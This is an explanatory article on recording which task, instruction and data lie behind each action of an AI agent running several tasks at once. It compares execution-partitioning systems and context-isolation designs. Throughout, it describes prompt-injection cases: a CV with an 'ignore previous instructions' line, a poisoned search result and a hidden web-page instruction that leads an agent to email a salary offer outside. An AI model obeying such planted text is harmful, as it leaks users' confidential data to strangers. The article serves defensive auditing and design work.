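# Provenance tracking for AI agents that work on many tasks at once

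## What has to be attributed when one agent has several tasks

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, reading files, sending email or spending money. Provenance tracking means recording, for each action, the task it served, the instruction that triggered it and the data it carried. Investigators of computer break-ins have long kept such records for ordinary programs. Tracking is harder for agents because a language model decides what to do and because one agent now often works on several tasks at once.

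### How a tool-using agent works

A chatbot can help word an email, but Ortutay explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

The model itself only produces text. Developers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description of when to use it, and a fixed format for its inputs. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026), a paper on making agents cheaper to run, describes how the model then outputs a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and its inputs (arguments). The surrounding software parses the request and carries it out. In the paper's example, sending Alice's passport to the personnel department takes four calls: one to look up her employee number, one to fetch her passport, one to find the department's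 address and one to send the email. The last call has a side effect, a lasting change outside the model.

After each call the result goes back to the model. In the simpler designs that *SAGE* (2026) compares, the software adds the result, or the error message, to the list of messages and runs the model again, and the loop ends when a response contains no tool call. So the text in front of the model keeps growing. This text is the context: the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, the model's own earlier outputs and every tool result so far. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, write a run as a sequence of steps

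$$s_i = \langle tool_i,\ args_i,\ result_i \rangle$$

and define the context at step $i$ as the concatenation of all earlier inputs, outputs and reasoning. Concatenation is meant literally. The software lays the pieces end to end, and the model computes its next output from the whole string.

The model's output doesn't identify which piece of its context prompted it. Suppose twelve documents are in the context and the model emits a call to send an email. The call has fields for the recipient and the body, but none for the document that prompted it. There is also no line of code to inspect. In an ordinary program, a rule such as "refuse the payment if the balance is too low" sits at a known place, and a debugger can show which value decided the outcome. The model's equivalent of that branch happens inside its network weights, as Cai and colleagues point out, and the log of the run doesn't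 record it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, sorts the links between events by the kind of evidence that can establish them. A log alone shows that a tool call produced a certain output, or that a step had a certain document available to it. Whether the step depended on the document always has to be inferred, and the order of events isn't enough to infer it. Someone has to rerun the step without the document, or do something equivalent.

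Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Wang and colleagues class a link that rests on this written reasoning as a self-report, the weakest grade of evidence they recognise.

### Why many tasks now share one agent

Personal agents are the most visible case. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, can connect to and control a user's email, calendar or health information (Albergotti, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, 2026). A user can give a Dot a goal and leave it to work while it has several other projects under way (Riley, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents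 in ChatGPT*, 2026). The Dot keeps its context when it moves from ChatGPT to Slack, so nobody has to explain the project again.

A task here means a piece of work for the agent that is requested by a user or triggered by an event the user has authorised, with its own goal and permissions. A session is one continuous run of the agent and may contain many tasks. The boundaries of a task are not always obvious. Riley reports that one early tester of Dots had forgotten to bill a publication, and that the tester's agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. A tracker has to assign that invoice to a task, even though the user never typed a request for it.

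The other reason to mix tasks is speed, because an agent that waits for each tool's result sits idle. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one task needs the calls $f_1, f_3, f_5$ in that order and another needs $f_2, f_4$. The agent issues $f_1$, learns that the result is not ready, switches to the other task and issues $f_2$, then returns to the first task when its result arrives. The log therefore interleaves calls from the two tasks. *AsyncTool* tests 19 models on 712 cases, each with two or three tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed every task correctly in 38% of cases. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the score is a poor guide to current agents, but the weaker models' errors are informative. They continued a task before the result it depended on had come back, neglected one task for another, or confused the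 tools.

### Instructions hidden in data

The missing record of causes matters more because some of the text in the context comes from people with no right to direct the agent. Web pages and strangers' emails are in the same string as the user's requests. This allows prompt injection, an attack that gets the agent to follow instructions hidden in the data it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model treats the text as an order.

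In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against equating prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Both attacks smuggle commands in as data. SQL injection can be prevented because the programmer can mark in advance which part of a query is data, and the database will never execute that part. A language model has no separate notion of data and instruction, and only predicts the next token (the next fragment of text). David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and recommends limiting what the system can do and keeping logs that are full enough to reveal an attack. In provenance tracking, "instruction" therefore has to cover any text that tells the agent to do something, whether or not the author had the right to give that instruction.

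Two more terms come from the analysis of ordinary programs. A source is a place where data enters the agent, and a sink is a tool call that can do harm, such as sending an email or running code. Cai and colleagues define a source more narrowly, as a tool whose results may contain an attacker's text. Their definition suits the study of injection, but the wider one is more useful when an agent has several tasks, because it also covers data such as a confidential personnel file, which no attacker wrote but which can still reach someone who shouldn't see it.

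A source can affect a sink in two ways. One is content flow, where the source's content appears in the action, either copied or reworded. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, an agent researches a topic and writes a memo. A web page contains a hidden request to work a confidential patient note into the memo in polished language. The memo then describes the patient's lung cancer and treatment without repeating any exact phrase from the note.

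In control influence, the source changes what the agent decides to do, though none of its content need appear in the action. For example, an email containing the word "urgent" might lead the agent to run a certain tool. Cai and colleagues define this kind of influence by whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments if the source were replaced with neutral text. In their worked example, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to send all findings to an outside web address before doing anything else, and the agent obeys. The address in the agent's call matches the one in the search result, although they describe such attacks as leaving no trace in the data at the sink. The example therefore combines control influence, in the decision to send, with content flow, in the address, and real injections will often do the same.

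A provenance graph represents all this together. Its nodes are data and actions, and its edges show which of them influenced which. The edges don't show whether an action was justified. Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from justification, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it.

### Three questions about every action

For each action, a tracker has to determine which task the agent ran it for, which instruction caused it, and which data it carried.

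With one task and no attacker, there is hardly any need to separate who asked for an action, which instruction led to it, and where its data came from. The user asks for a payment, that request is the instruction, and the data comes from the records the agent opened to make the payment. Once several tasks share a context, each of the three can trace back to a different place.

The task is the easiest to record because a call can carry an identifier. In AsyncTool, the model has to state the task's identifier in every response, so the attribution is a self-report. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's actions into database-style transactions, makes the surrounding software responsible for attribution instead. A call with side effects cannot run without a transaction identifier, and later calls in the same task have to reuse it. The paper's reason is that agents spread their work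 over several turns, retry failed calls and mix reads with tentative writes, so a call's position in the log does not reliably show which task it belongs to.

A task identifier isn't enough to determine which instruction led to a call or where the call's data came from. Even when the identifier is correct, the agent may have been following a stranger's instruction. A tracker has to establish control influence to find the instruction, and content flow to find the source of the data, which may be a file the agent opened for another task.

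### A running example

Suppose one agent has three tasks in a single session.

| Task | What the agent reads | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A: pay a supplier | 4 trusted company records, one of which (the bank balance) it does not use | Makes the payment |
| B: compare laptops | 5 public web pages, the fourth of which hides an instruction | Writes the laptop report |
| C: draft a reply to a job candidate | 3 confidential files, one of them a salary offer | Saves the draft |

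It also does something that nobody asked for: it sends an email containing the salary offer to an outside address. That makes 12 reads followed by 4 actions. Every read comes before every action, so all 12 texts are in the context each time the agent acts. (The user's own requests are there too, but the counts below cover only the reads.)

The most cautious approach is to attribute every action to the whole session. Anything in the context might have influenced any later action, so each action gets an edge from each read, and the graph has 4 × 12 = 48 possible causal links. These include both true causes of the email, but they are very hard to find because the email has the same 12 possible causes as the harmless draft. The graph also makes the supplier's payment appear to depend on laptop reviews. Researchers who study break-ins on ordinary computers call this failure dependence explosion.

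Attributing by task produces far fewer edges. The payment is linked to the 4 company records, the report to the 5 web pages and the draft to the 3 confidential files. The email is linked to the 5 web pages of task B, because the agent sends it while working on the laptop comparison. This gives 4 + 5 + 3 + 5 = 17 edges and removes 31. One of the removed edges linked the salary file to the email, so an investigator working from this graph would never learn that confidential data had leaked. Some of the 17 edges are also wrong, because the graph still shows the bank balance as a cause of the payment and shows four unrelated web pages as causes of the email.

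Filing the email under C instead also fails. The total falls to 15 and the salary file is included again, but page 4 is left out, and with it any sign of an attack. The email has two causes, and filing it under any single task leaves one of them out.

In a correct record of the email, one edge traces the instruction and the outside address to page 4, which the agent read during task B. The other traces the data to the salary file, which it read during task C. The record lists B only as the task the agent was working on when it sent the email, because the user's request in B was for a comparison of laptops, which gave the agent no reason to mail out a job candidate's salary.

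## Choosing the unit to which each action is charged

The running example has 48 links because the graph treats the whole session as a single node, so each of the 4 outputs is linked to all 12 inputs. People who investigate break-ins on ordinary computers had the same problem with long-running programs. They split each program's run into smaller pieces and gave each piece its own node, a technique called execution partitioning.

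An operating system can log every system call, which is a request from a program to do something such as read a file or open a network connection. Starting from a suspicious file, an investigator uses this log to find the process (the running program) that wrote it, and then everything that process had read beforehand. That works for a program that starts, does one job and exits. A browser may load hundreds of pages before the user closes it, and the log does not show which of them led to the file. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, express dependence explosion as a multiplication: a node with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs has up to $m \times n$ possible flows through it. If an investigator cuts the node into units, and unit $i$ has $m_i$ inputs and $n_i$ outputs, the count falls to

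$$\sum_i m_i n_i$$

plus any links that run between units. For the three tasks of the running example, with the email filed under B, the sum is 4 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 17.

### BEEP: one pass of the loop as one unit

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a small attack. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites in Firefox and received 14 emails in the mail program Pine, with both programs open throughout. The user clicked a link in one of the emails, a phishing message, and Firefox downloaded a Trojan that opened a back door. An administrator later noticed a strange process and wanted to know where it came from. Using the ordinary Linux audit log, she could trace it to Firefox, but any of Firefox's 225 network connections could have supplied the file. She could then trace Firefox's activity back to Pine, but any of the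 emails could have been the source.

Attributing an output to the input just before it can identify the wrong source. Here, the connection closest in time to the file write was to Google. Firefox loads several tabs at once, so their reads and writes interleave in the log. It also delays file writes. The thread handling a tab (a thread is one strand of execution inside a process) puts the write in a work queue, and an idle thread carries it out later. Between the page view and the write, the log recorded activity on 21 harmless connections.

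Using threads as the units fails too. The page view and the file write happen in different threads, so dividing by thread separates the cause from its effect. Large programs also reuse a pool of threads for successive requests, so two events in the same thread may be unrelated.

BEEP, the system that Lee and colleagues built, relies on the loop in which long-running programs spend most of their time. The program waits for an event such as a click or a request, handles it, and waits for the next. One pass through the loop usually handles one input, so BEEP makes each pass an execution unit with its own node. This approach depends on such loops being common, and Lee and colleagues found one in all 94 of the long-running Linux programs they checked, 51 of them servers and 43 with user interfaces.

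BEEP has to find the loops in compiled programs, without the source code. It uses a few training runs and keeps only loops that make system calls to receive input or produce output and are either at the top level of the program or directly inside a top-level loop. Nine of Firefox's 25,564 loops qualify.

One request may need several units, though. In the Apache web server, a listener thread accepts a connection and queues a record of it, which a worker thread then takes from the queue to answer the request. The audit log cannot capture this hand-over because it happens in memory. Logging every memory access that crosses from one unit to another would bring the explosion back, because Apache also updates a shared log buffer after each request, and that buffer connects all of a worker's units. BEEP uses training runs to distinguish the two kinds of memory, since each pass of a loop touches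 a different queue record but the same log buffer. It therefore monitors only instructions that access a different object on each pass, provided those objects connect units. In Firefox, this leaves two of 671 candidate instructions to monitor.

BEEP investigates a suspicious event by reading the log backwards from it. When it reaches a relevant unit, it adds to the graph that unit's inputs and any unit connected to it through monitored memory, but leaves out the other units of the same process. The graphs for the phishing attack compare as follows.

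| Method | Processes | Files | Network and other channels | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| Cutting the run at each network read | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

A smaller graph can be worse if it leaves out essential edges. BEEP's graph contains the phishing email and the malicious site. An older method, which cuts at each network read, removes more than half of the edges, including some needed to trace the Trojan back to the phishing email.

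In another case study, an employee opens three secret files and two web pages in the text editor Vim. He copies text from the first secret file into one of the web pages and downloads that page from home. Everything happens inside one Vim process, and the last secret file Vim reads before writing the page is the third, which did not leak. BEEP finds the right file because it logs the link between the pass that copied the text and the pass that pasted it. Its graph has 6 edges, compared with 51 in the audit log's graph. The salary offer in the running example moves from one piece of work into another in much the same way, and partitioning would miss both leaks without a record of such transfers.

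BEEP adds little overhead. Programs ran less than 1.4% slower, and logs grew by 12.28% on average, although Firefox's grew by 37.1%. Tracking data through every instruction is more exact but slows a program by a factor of 2 to 10 or more, according to Li and colleagues. BEEP's main weakness is that it will not monitor a hand-over between units if no training run exercises it, which breaks the chain of causes at that point.

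### MPI: letting developers mark the task

A pass of the loop is often much smaller than anything a person would call a task. Ma, Zhai and colleagues, in *MPI* (2017), give the example of Transmission, a file-sharing program whose main loop wakes once a second. Downloading a single file takes thousands of passes, and so creates thousands of units. Five minutes of browsing in 11 Firefox tabs also produced a graph with thousands of nodes, because scrolling a page or moving the mouse over a link starts a new pass. The training problem appeared in Firefox too, where the training runs had not included the "back" button, so the causal chain broke at a page where the user had gone back.

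MPI relies on the observation that programs usually represent their tasks as data structures. A browser has an object for each tab, and Vim has one for each open file. The developer marks the structure that represents a task, an expression that tells its instances apart (for Vim, the file's path), and the variable that changes when the program switches between instances. MPI's compiler stage then inserts instructions wherever the code changes that variable. The log charges the program's system calls to the new instance until the variable changes again. The developer also marks channels between tasks, such as Vim's internal clipboard. Firefox, with about eight million lines of code, needed 36 marks, from which MPI worked out 6,867 places to instrument.

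MPI also marks background work. When a browser tab sends another thread a request to look up an address or decode an image, MPI attaches the tab's identity to the request. The thread works under that identity until it takes the next request from its queue. If a sub-task creates further sub-tasks, they inherit the same identity.

Developers can mark several structures, which lets an investigator divide the same run in different ways. Firefox divides by window, tab, website or page, and these divisions overlap because one tab may show several sites and one site may be open in several tabs. In one case study, an administrator has accidentally given many users of a file server access to classified files and needs to find out who downloaded what. BEEP's graph has a unit for each command and 962 nodes in total. MPI's graph has 224 nodes when divided by connection and 78 when divided by user. Dividing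 by user also groups one person's downloads from several network addresses. Ma and colleagues point out that regrouping BEEP's graph afterwards could not have produced the smaller graphs, because BEEP's log does not show which connection or user a delegated sub-task belonged to.

Larger units lose detail. MPI treats all events within a unit as related, so when the unit is a tab, an investigator cannot tell which inputs led to which outputs. Larger units also don't always make attack graphs much smaller. On 13 attacks taken from earlier research, MPI needed on average a quarter as many units as BEEP, but its attack graphs still had 92% as many nodes and 83% as many edges, because those attacks had spread along simple paths.

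### Asbestos: keeping users apart inside one program

BEEP and MPI separate the tasks in a run after it has happened. Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, in *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (2005), used the same kind of event loop to keep tasks separate during the run. Their example is a web server that holds private data for thousands of users. They wanted to prevent an attacker who took over the server's code while it was serving one user from getting another user's data.

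Asbestos attaches labels to processes. A label records, among other things, whose data a process has received, and it spreads to any process that receives a message from that one. The kernel (the core of the operating system) blocks a message if its label exceeds what the recipient may accept. Once an ordinary server has handled data from two users, its label includes both, and it may no longer reply to either. Giving each user a separate thread doesn't help because threads share memory, and giving each user a full process uses a lot of memory.

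The solution is the event process. The server starts up once, then hands control to the kernel through a special system call. When the first message for a new user arrives, the kernel creates an event process that begins with the server's initial memory and its own copy of the label. Whenever the event process changes a page of memory (a 4 KB block), the kernel gives it a private copy of that page. The event process yields when it finishes handling the message, and the kernel saves its private pages and label, then restores them when the same user's next message arrives. The code still looks like a simple event loop to the programmer, but when it runs for one user, its memory doesn't contain the other users' data.

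An idle user session used about 1.5 pages of memory, or roughly 6 KB. In a test designed to maximize memory use, a session in the middle of a request used up to eight more pages. With 10,000 sessions, the server handled about half as many connections per second as Apache.

Users can still share their data when they want to. Efstathopoulos and colleagues let certain programs remove one user's mark from data, for example to publish that user's profile. If an attacker takes over such a program, only that user's data is at risk.

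Asbestos isolates users from one another. In the running example, all three tasks belong to the same user, so Asbestos's choice of unit would not separate the salary offer from the malicious web page.

### What each unit gets wrong for an agent

None of the experiments above involved a language model, so extending these methods to agents relies on analogy. The analogy looks close at first, because Cai and colleagues model an agent as an event-driven loop. This suggests treating each pass through the loop, which consists of one model call and the tool call it produces, as a unit.

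BEEP's approach fails for an agent's context. In Apache, the queue record carries a request from one unit to the next, while the log buffer carries nothing of interest. BEEP can separate the two because they are different objects in memory. An agent's context serves both purposes. Every pass reads all of it and adds to it, as with the log buffer, but the contents of a file can reach a later action only through the context. A tracker that ignores the context finds no links in the running example, because each of the four actions happens in a pass that reads no documents. If the tracker follows the context, all 48 links return.

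Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) also argue in *HANSARD* that the problem in a shared context is more severe than the dependence explosion that led to execution partitioning, because every token is a potential cause of every later action. They propose an architecture in which the software around the agent divides the context by origin, so that each stretch of text inserted from one source at one time is a separate unit. This is a good way to divide the inputs, and it gives 12 units in the running example. But it leaves 48 candidate links, so their design needs further tests to remove the false ones, and it doesn't settle which piece of work an action belongs to. The table compares four answers to that question.

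| Unit | Links in the running example | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single model call | 0 without the shared context, 48 with it | Cuts an action off from earlier reads, or connects it to all of them |
| User turn | 48 if one message requests all three tasks | Merges tasks requested together, splits a task that takes several messages, and has no place for work the agent starts itself |
| Task | 17 | Misses data that comes from another task |
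| Session | 48 | Connects everything, and hides who asked for what |

Existing tools often end up charging actions to the session. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentLoupe* that when these tools record an agent's effects at the level of the operating system, a whole session becomes one node. This loses the most detail when several people share a session. *μ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, includes a case in which five people discuss a restaurant booking with an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Live.

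Avery has permission to read the reservation and Cameron does not. When Cameron asked for the size of the party, the agent mistook Cameron for Avery and twice looked up the reservation under Avery's identity. A record kept by session would not reveal the error, since someone in the session did have permission. The error is visible only if the record ties each call to the person who asked for it.

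User turns are easy to mark, and they work well when each message asks for one thing. In AgentLoupe, each independent prompt starts a new chain that keeps a link to the old one. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, finds that an investigator can often follow the order of messages within a session from a user's request to a tool call. But the study also needs separate categories for actions that the agent initiated itself and actions whose origin nobody can determine. The unbilled invoice that one tester's Dot noticed and prepared would count as agent-initiated.

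The task is the best of the four units because goals and permissions belong to tasks, and an investigator needs both to judge whether an action was proper. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes this approach in an agent that diagnoses database failures. The agent opens a new record for each incident and first writes down what triggered the work and whose authority it is acting on. It then adds its plans, individual steps and verdict to the same record.

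Task units still need links between them, which are the other part of BEEP's method. Adding the missing link from the salary file to the email brings the running example to 18 links, including those from both true causes of the email. Removing the five false links requires evidence about individual inputs, which no choice of unit for the actions can provide.

It makes sense, then, to charge each action to a task and also record the identifiers of its session, user message and model call. An investigator can then regroup the log by any of them, much as MPI regroups a browser's history by tab or by site. MPI's file-server case suggests that the software should store the task identifier as the agent works, because regrouping by task may be impossible later without it.

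There is some evidence against that last point. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered tasks from recordings that had no task labels. Their method uses language models to group clicks and keystrokes into activities, and compares each activity with a running profile of every task found so far, including file names and other recurring details. The activity joins the closest task or starts a new one. To test the method, they took recordings that each showed one person doing one task, cut each into two to four segments, and shuffled together the segments of 2 to 15 recordings. The recovered grouping scored 0.974 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

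That score is impressive, and the method could make a log usable even if it was kept without task identifiers. But the test was easier than the running example, because the recordings were made separately and no task could use data from another. The method also assigns every activity to exactly one task, so it would record only one of the email's two causes.

### When tasks split, merge, resume or start other tasks

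A task's boundaries can change while the agent is working. Few of the sources above deal with this directly for agents, so the rules below are mostly inferences from how the older systems behave.

MPI's rule for background threads also works well when a task splits. Each part gets its own identifier and keeps the parent's. An agent often splits a task by handing part of it to a sub-agent, a second agent that works on its behalf. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the log should then record the task, the permissions passed on, and the inputs with their origins and labels. Ordinary software can check that the sub-agent's permissions do not exceed the parent's, without using a model. The log should also record the sub-agent's result with its labels. If a sub-agent reads page 4 and returns an unlabeled summary, the parent's record would show the summary as the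 agent's own work, although a stranger's instruction may have shaped it.

Merging tasks is harder. Suppose the user asks the agent to add the winning laptop to the job candidate's offer, a request that draws on both B and C. The new task should have its own identifier and links to B and C. Relabeling B and C as one task would be simpler, but it would make it look as if the laptop comparison had been allowed to use the salary offer from the start. Asbestos has the same problem when a process holds two users' data, and it blocks that data until a program with the right privilege removes a mark. The user's new request can give the agent that permission for this purpose only.

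Sometimes two apparent tasks turn out to be one. Jiang and colleagues found that their method split a task when its goal drifted or when a long interruption separated its parts, and they added a final pass to merge the pieces. A provenance log can record such a merge as a link between the two task identifiers, which leaves the original entries intact in case the merge is a mistake.

A resumed task should keep its old identifier, even in a new session. In *Richard* (2026), a voice assistant for phones, ending a conversation does not cancel the tasks running in the background, and a task waiting for information goes back into the queue when the user provides it. Cancelling a task does not undo what it has already written to outside services, so a cancelled task has to stay in the graph.

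The system has to keep the labels, as well as the identifier, through the interruption. *MemLineage* (2026) criticises an earlier defence for erasing its labels at the end of each run, and instead stores labels with the entries in the agent's long-term memory. If the agent saves a note based on page 4 today and resumes the laptop comparison next week, the note is still labelled as based on an outside source.

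When one task starts another with a different goal, the second needs a new identifier, a link to the task that started it, and a record of whose authority it has. A scheduled reminder that the user set up can start a task, but the hidden instruction on page 4 cannot, because nobody with authority over the agent approved it. Opening a task D, "send the salary offer", would make the attack look like legitimate work, because the email would appear to fit D's goal perfectly, whereas it is plainly out of place when charged to B.

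## Keeping tasks apart in context and memory

In the running example, the salary offer reached an outside address because the agent kept all three tasks in one context. If the surrounding software gave each task its own context, the model comparing laptops could still follow the instruction on page 4 and send an email, but the email could not contain the salary offer because the offer would not be in that model's context.

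Separate contexts also make attribution easier. A text from one task cannot influence an action in another unless something carries it across, so a tracker can omit links between tasks without testing them. The graph has the same 17 links that attributing actions by task gave in the shared context, but now no true cause is missing. The tracker still can't tell which of the five web pages influenced an action, because all five are in task B's context.

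Text can still pass between tasks through a handover between agents, a shared memory, a file, or a tool that reaches more than the task needs. If the agent can open any of the user's files while it compares laptops, an instruction on page 4 can lead it to open the salary offer again, and the leak still happens. The log would at least record a laptop comparison opening a salary file, which is much easier to spot than an influence inside a shared context. To prevent the leak, the software has to restrict each task's tools as well as its context.

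Operating systems give each process its own memory, so programs that run one after another exchange results only through explicit channels such as pipes and temporary files. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, looked for an equivalent in four open-source agents: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs a whole agent inside a sandbox. They found no deliberate isolation policy in any of them. Tools called one after another leave their results in the same context, so one tool's output can influence how the next is used. Some separation happens by accident when the software summarizes an overfull context. NemoClaw's sandbox protects the computer from the agent but does not separate the agent's tasks.

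As a remedy, Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a context that holds only the data it needs, with explicit inputs and outputs. They also suggest labeling the pieces of text in a context with their provenance. They argue that this is feasible but did not build it.

### Four designs

The simplest design is one shared context. It uses the fewest resources, and whatever the agent learns in one task is immediately available in the others.

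In the second design, a main agent hands work to sub-agents that start with fresh contexts. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Code works this way, giving each sub-agent its own context and standing instructions and a restricted set of tools. Everything the sub-agent reads stays out of the main context, so a tracker has two texts to log for each delegated task, the assignment and the result. However, the main agent still collects the results of every task in its own context. If the sub-agent comparing laptops returns a summary that repeats the instruction on page 4, that instruction enters the main context along with the other sub-agents' results.

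Hua and colleagues also describe a way to keep bulky data out of a context. The software stores a document elsewhere and shows the model only a short reference, which the model can use to fetch the full text. This helps attribution because each fetch is a tool call that leaves a log entry, and the contents of a document the model never fetched cannot have influenced what it did.

In the third design, a router model reads every incoming message and event, decides which task it belongs to, and writes a ticket for a worker agent with a separate context. The workers are well separated from one another, but the router's own context contains material from every task, and each ticket is the router's rewording of what the user asked for. A hidden instruction in an email that the router reads could therefore shape a ticket for an unrelated task.

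*Context as a Resource* (Tian, Hu and Du, 2026) proposes a fourth design, in which each task has a context cell. A classifier assigns every incoming message to a cell. If a message asks for several unrelated things, the main model splits it up first. The classifier only outputs probabilities, so it may send a message to the wrong cell but cannot reword it. A task stays in the same cell from the first clarifying question to the finished work. The cell starts out read-only, and when the user confirms a coding request, the software gives it a private copy of the code to edit.

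Information can pass between cells. The cells all begin with the same block of text, which contains working conventions and some verified results from earlier work. If one cell touches code that another has changed, the software alerts the first cell, which can look at what the other is doing. The software operates these channels between tasks, so it could log each use.

### What separation gains and costs

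Before proposing the cells, Tian and colleagues diagnosed the problems with existing designs. They ran each design on the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with the same underlying agent software and the same 150 episodes. Of these, 45 involved office work, 55 involved coding, and 50 mixed the two. The episodes interleaved requests with changes of plan, notifications and irrelevant chatter, and automatic checks determined whether the agent had done everything correctly. The comparison also included a team of agents that send each other messages.

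| Design | All 150 episodes | 12 episodes with a read-only caveat | Tokens per episode | Wait for a status reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared context | 66.0% | 4 correct | 2.44 million | 28 s |
| Main agent with sub-agents | 68.7% | 5 correct | 2.77 million | 38 s |
| Team of agents | 60.0% | 5 correct | 3.80 million | 42 s |
| Router and workers | 72.0% | 8 correct | 6.36 million | 12 s |
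| Context cells | 74.7% | 11 correct | 3.45 million | 7 s |

The single context scored 74.5% on coding alone but only 54.0% on the mixed episodes. It scored lowest, 33.3%, on the 12 episodes where one task carried a read-only caveat. In one of these, a user wants a briefing on a software project and adds that the agent should not modify the code, while a separate request is for a new feature in the same project. The caveat applies only to the briefing, but in a shared context it can also stop the agent from writing the feature. Separate workers don't fully solve this, because the router in this episode applied the caveat to everything and suppressed all the edits.

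This is control influence between tasks, and no attacker is involved. The user was entitled to give the instruction, but gave it for a different task. The influence is also hard to record, because its effect is that the agent did not make an edit, and a log of tool calls only shows calls that were made.

The router used 2.6 times as many tokens as the single context, because it rereads its history and writes new text as events arrive. Its tickets can also lose information. To measure this, Tian and colleagues changed their own system so that, once the user had clarified a task, the system passed it to a fresh context through a written ticket. On 11 episodes that depended on that clarification, the number of correct results fell from 9 to 3.

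Another problem appears when separate workers change the same thing. The researchers tested 10 pairs of coding requests that affected overlapping parts of a program. The router's workers got 90% of the pairs right in their private copies, but only 33.3% still passed after the software merged the two copies, averaged over three runs. In one pair, each worker had added an option to the same function, and the second merge overwrote the first worker's change. The single context avoids this problem because it makes both edits in one place, and it got 7 of the 10 pairs right in its only run.

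Context cells reached 63.3% on these pairs using a trial merge. The software combines the two changes in a private copy, where the agent resolves conflicts and runs tests before the main version is updated. The improvement came from the trial merge rather than the cells. Adding a trial merge to the router design raised the router's score in the first run from 10% to 80%, the same as the cells' score in that run. With only 10 pairs, the difference between 33.3% and 63.3% could also be luck (p = 0.156).

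A trial merge also helps with provenance. Two tasks contribute to a merged file, and the merge is when the software can identify both. If it records only the task that finished last, the other task's contribution is missing from the provenance graph.

The case for cells over the other designs is weaker than the table suggests. Their overall lead over the router is four episodes out of 150, which could easily be due to chance. On two other models, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, the single context did slightly better than the cells on a 60-episode subset, although the cells did better on the few read-only episodes. The main limitation is that these experiments measured only whether the agent completed its tasks. Nobody tried to inject instructions or steal data, so the results show that cells reduce accidental interference, but not how well they would resist an attacker.

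*CORPGEN*, an earlier Microsoft study by Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), tested agents on many more tasks, with up to 46 office tasks in one session. It describes how an agent working on both a sales report and an engineering report might be told to "update the Q4 spreadsheet" and pick the wrong one. The mistake then becomes part of the context for later decisions. As the load rose from about 12 tasks to 46, one agent's completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7%, and two other agents declined in a similar way. The CORPGEN system runs complex operations in sub-agents that return only structured results. With the same underlying agent, it completed 16.3% of the 46 tasks.

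These figures are consistent with tasks interfering with one another, but they don't establish it. The rates are very low, and 16.7% of 12 tasks is just two tasks. Jaye and colleagues also propose that overflowing contexts, dependencies between tasks, and the effort of constantly choosing what to do next contribute to the decline. They did not test isolation by itself. When they added CORPGEN's components one at a time, the biggest improvement came from letting the agent reuse examples of earlier successes. Although there were only 12 read-only episodes, they are better evidence of interference because the researchers knew which sentence was meant for which task.

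### Memory reconnects separate contexts

A context usually ends with its task, but many agents also have a long-term memory, which is text that the software saves and later inserts into other contexts. This memory can undo the separation between tasks. Suppose the agent saves a note about the salary offer while drafting the reply to the candidate. Later, while it compares laptops in a separate context, the instruction on page 4 leads it to search its memory for salaries. The note enters the context of task B, and the email can leak the offer again.

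The email now has 6 possible causes, the five web pages and the note, which brings the total to 18 links. How far an investigator gets from there depends on the note. If it has no recorded origin, the trail ends with the note itself. If it names task C, the trail leads to three confidential files, and if it names its source, the trail leads to the salary offer alone. (A file that one task writes and another reads can carry influence in the same way.)

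Hua and colleagues distinguish sharing information through memory from putting earlier text into another agent's prompt and from sending structured messages. In both of the latter cases, the software knows the sender and the recipient at the time of the transfer. When an agent writes to a shared memory, nobody knows yet which task will read the entry. The software therefore has to store any restrictions with the entry so that it can apply them months later.

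*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, proposes a rule for keeping tasks apart. It uses "state" for everything an agent retains, including memories, permissions and open commitments. Each piece of state has a scope, which covers the users, tasks, tools, groups and periods of time for which the agent may use it. Under the rule, an operation may keep or narrow a scope but must never silently widen it. For example, a fact that one user or agent wrote into a shared memory should not silently be used on behalf of another.

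Scopes can widen gradually. Ding and colleagues discuss research on how routine conversations can make an agent less likely to ask for confirmation, so that it could, for example, come to treat a preference for fast checkout as permission to buy things without asking. The word "silently" still allows changes that the user asks for, and the software can record the request as the reason.

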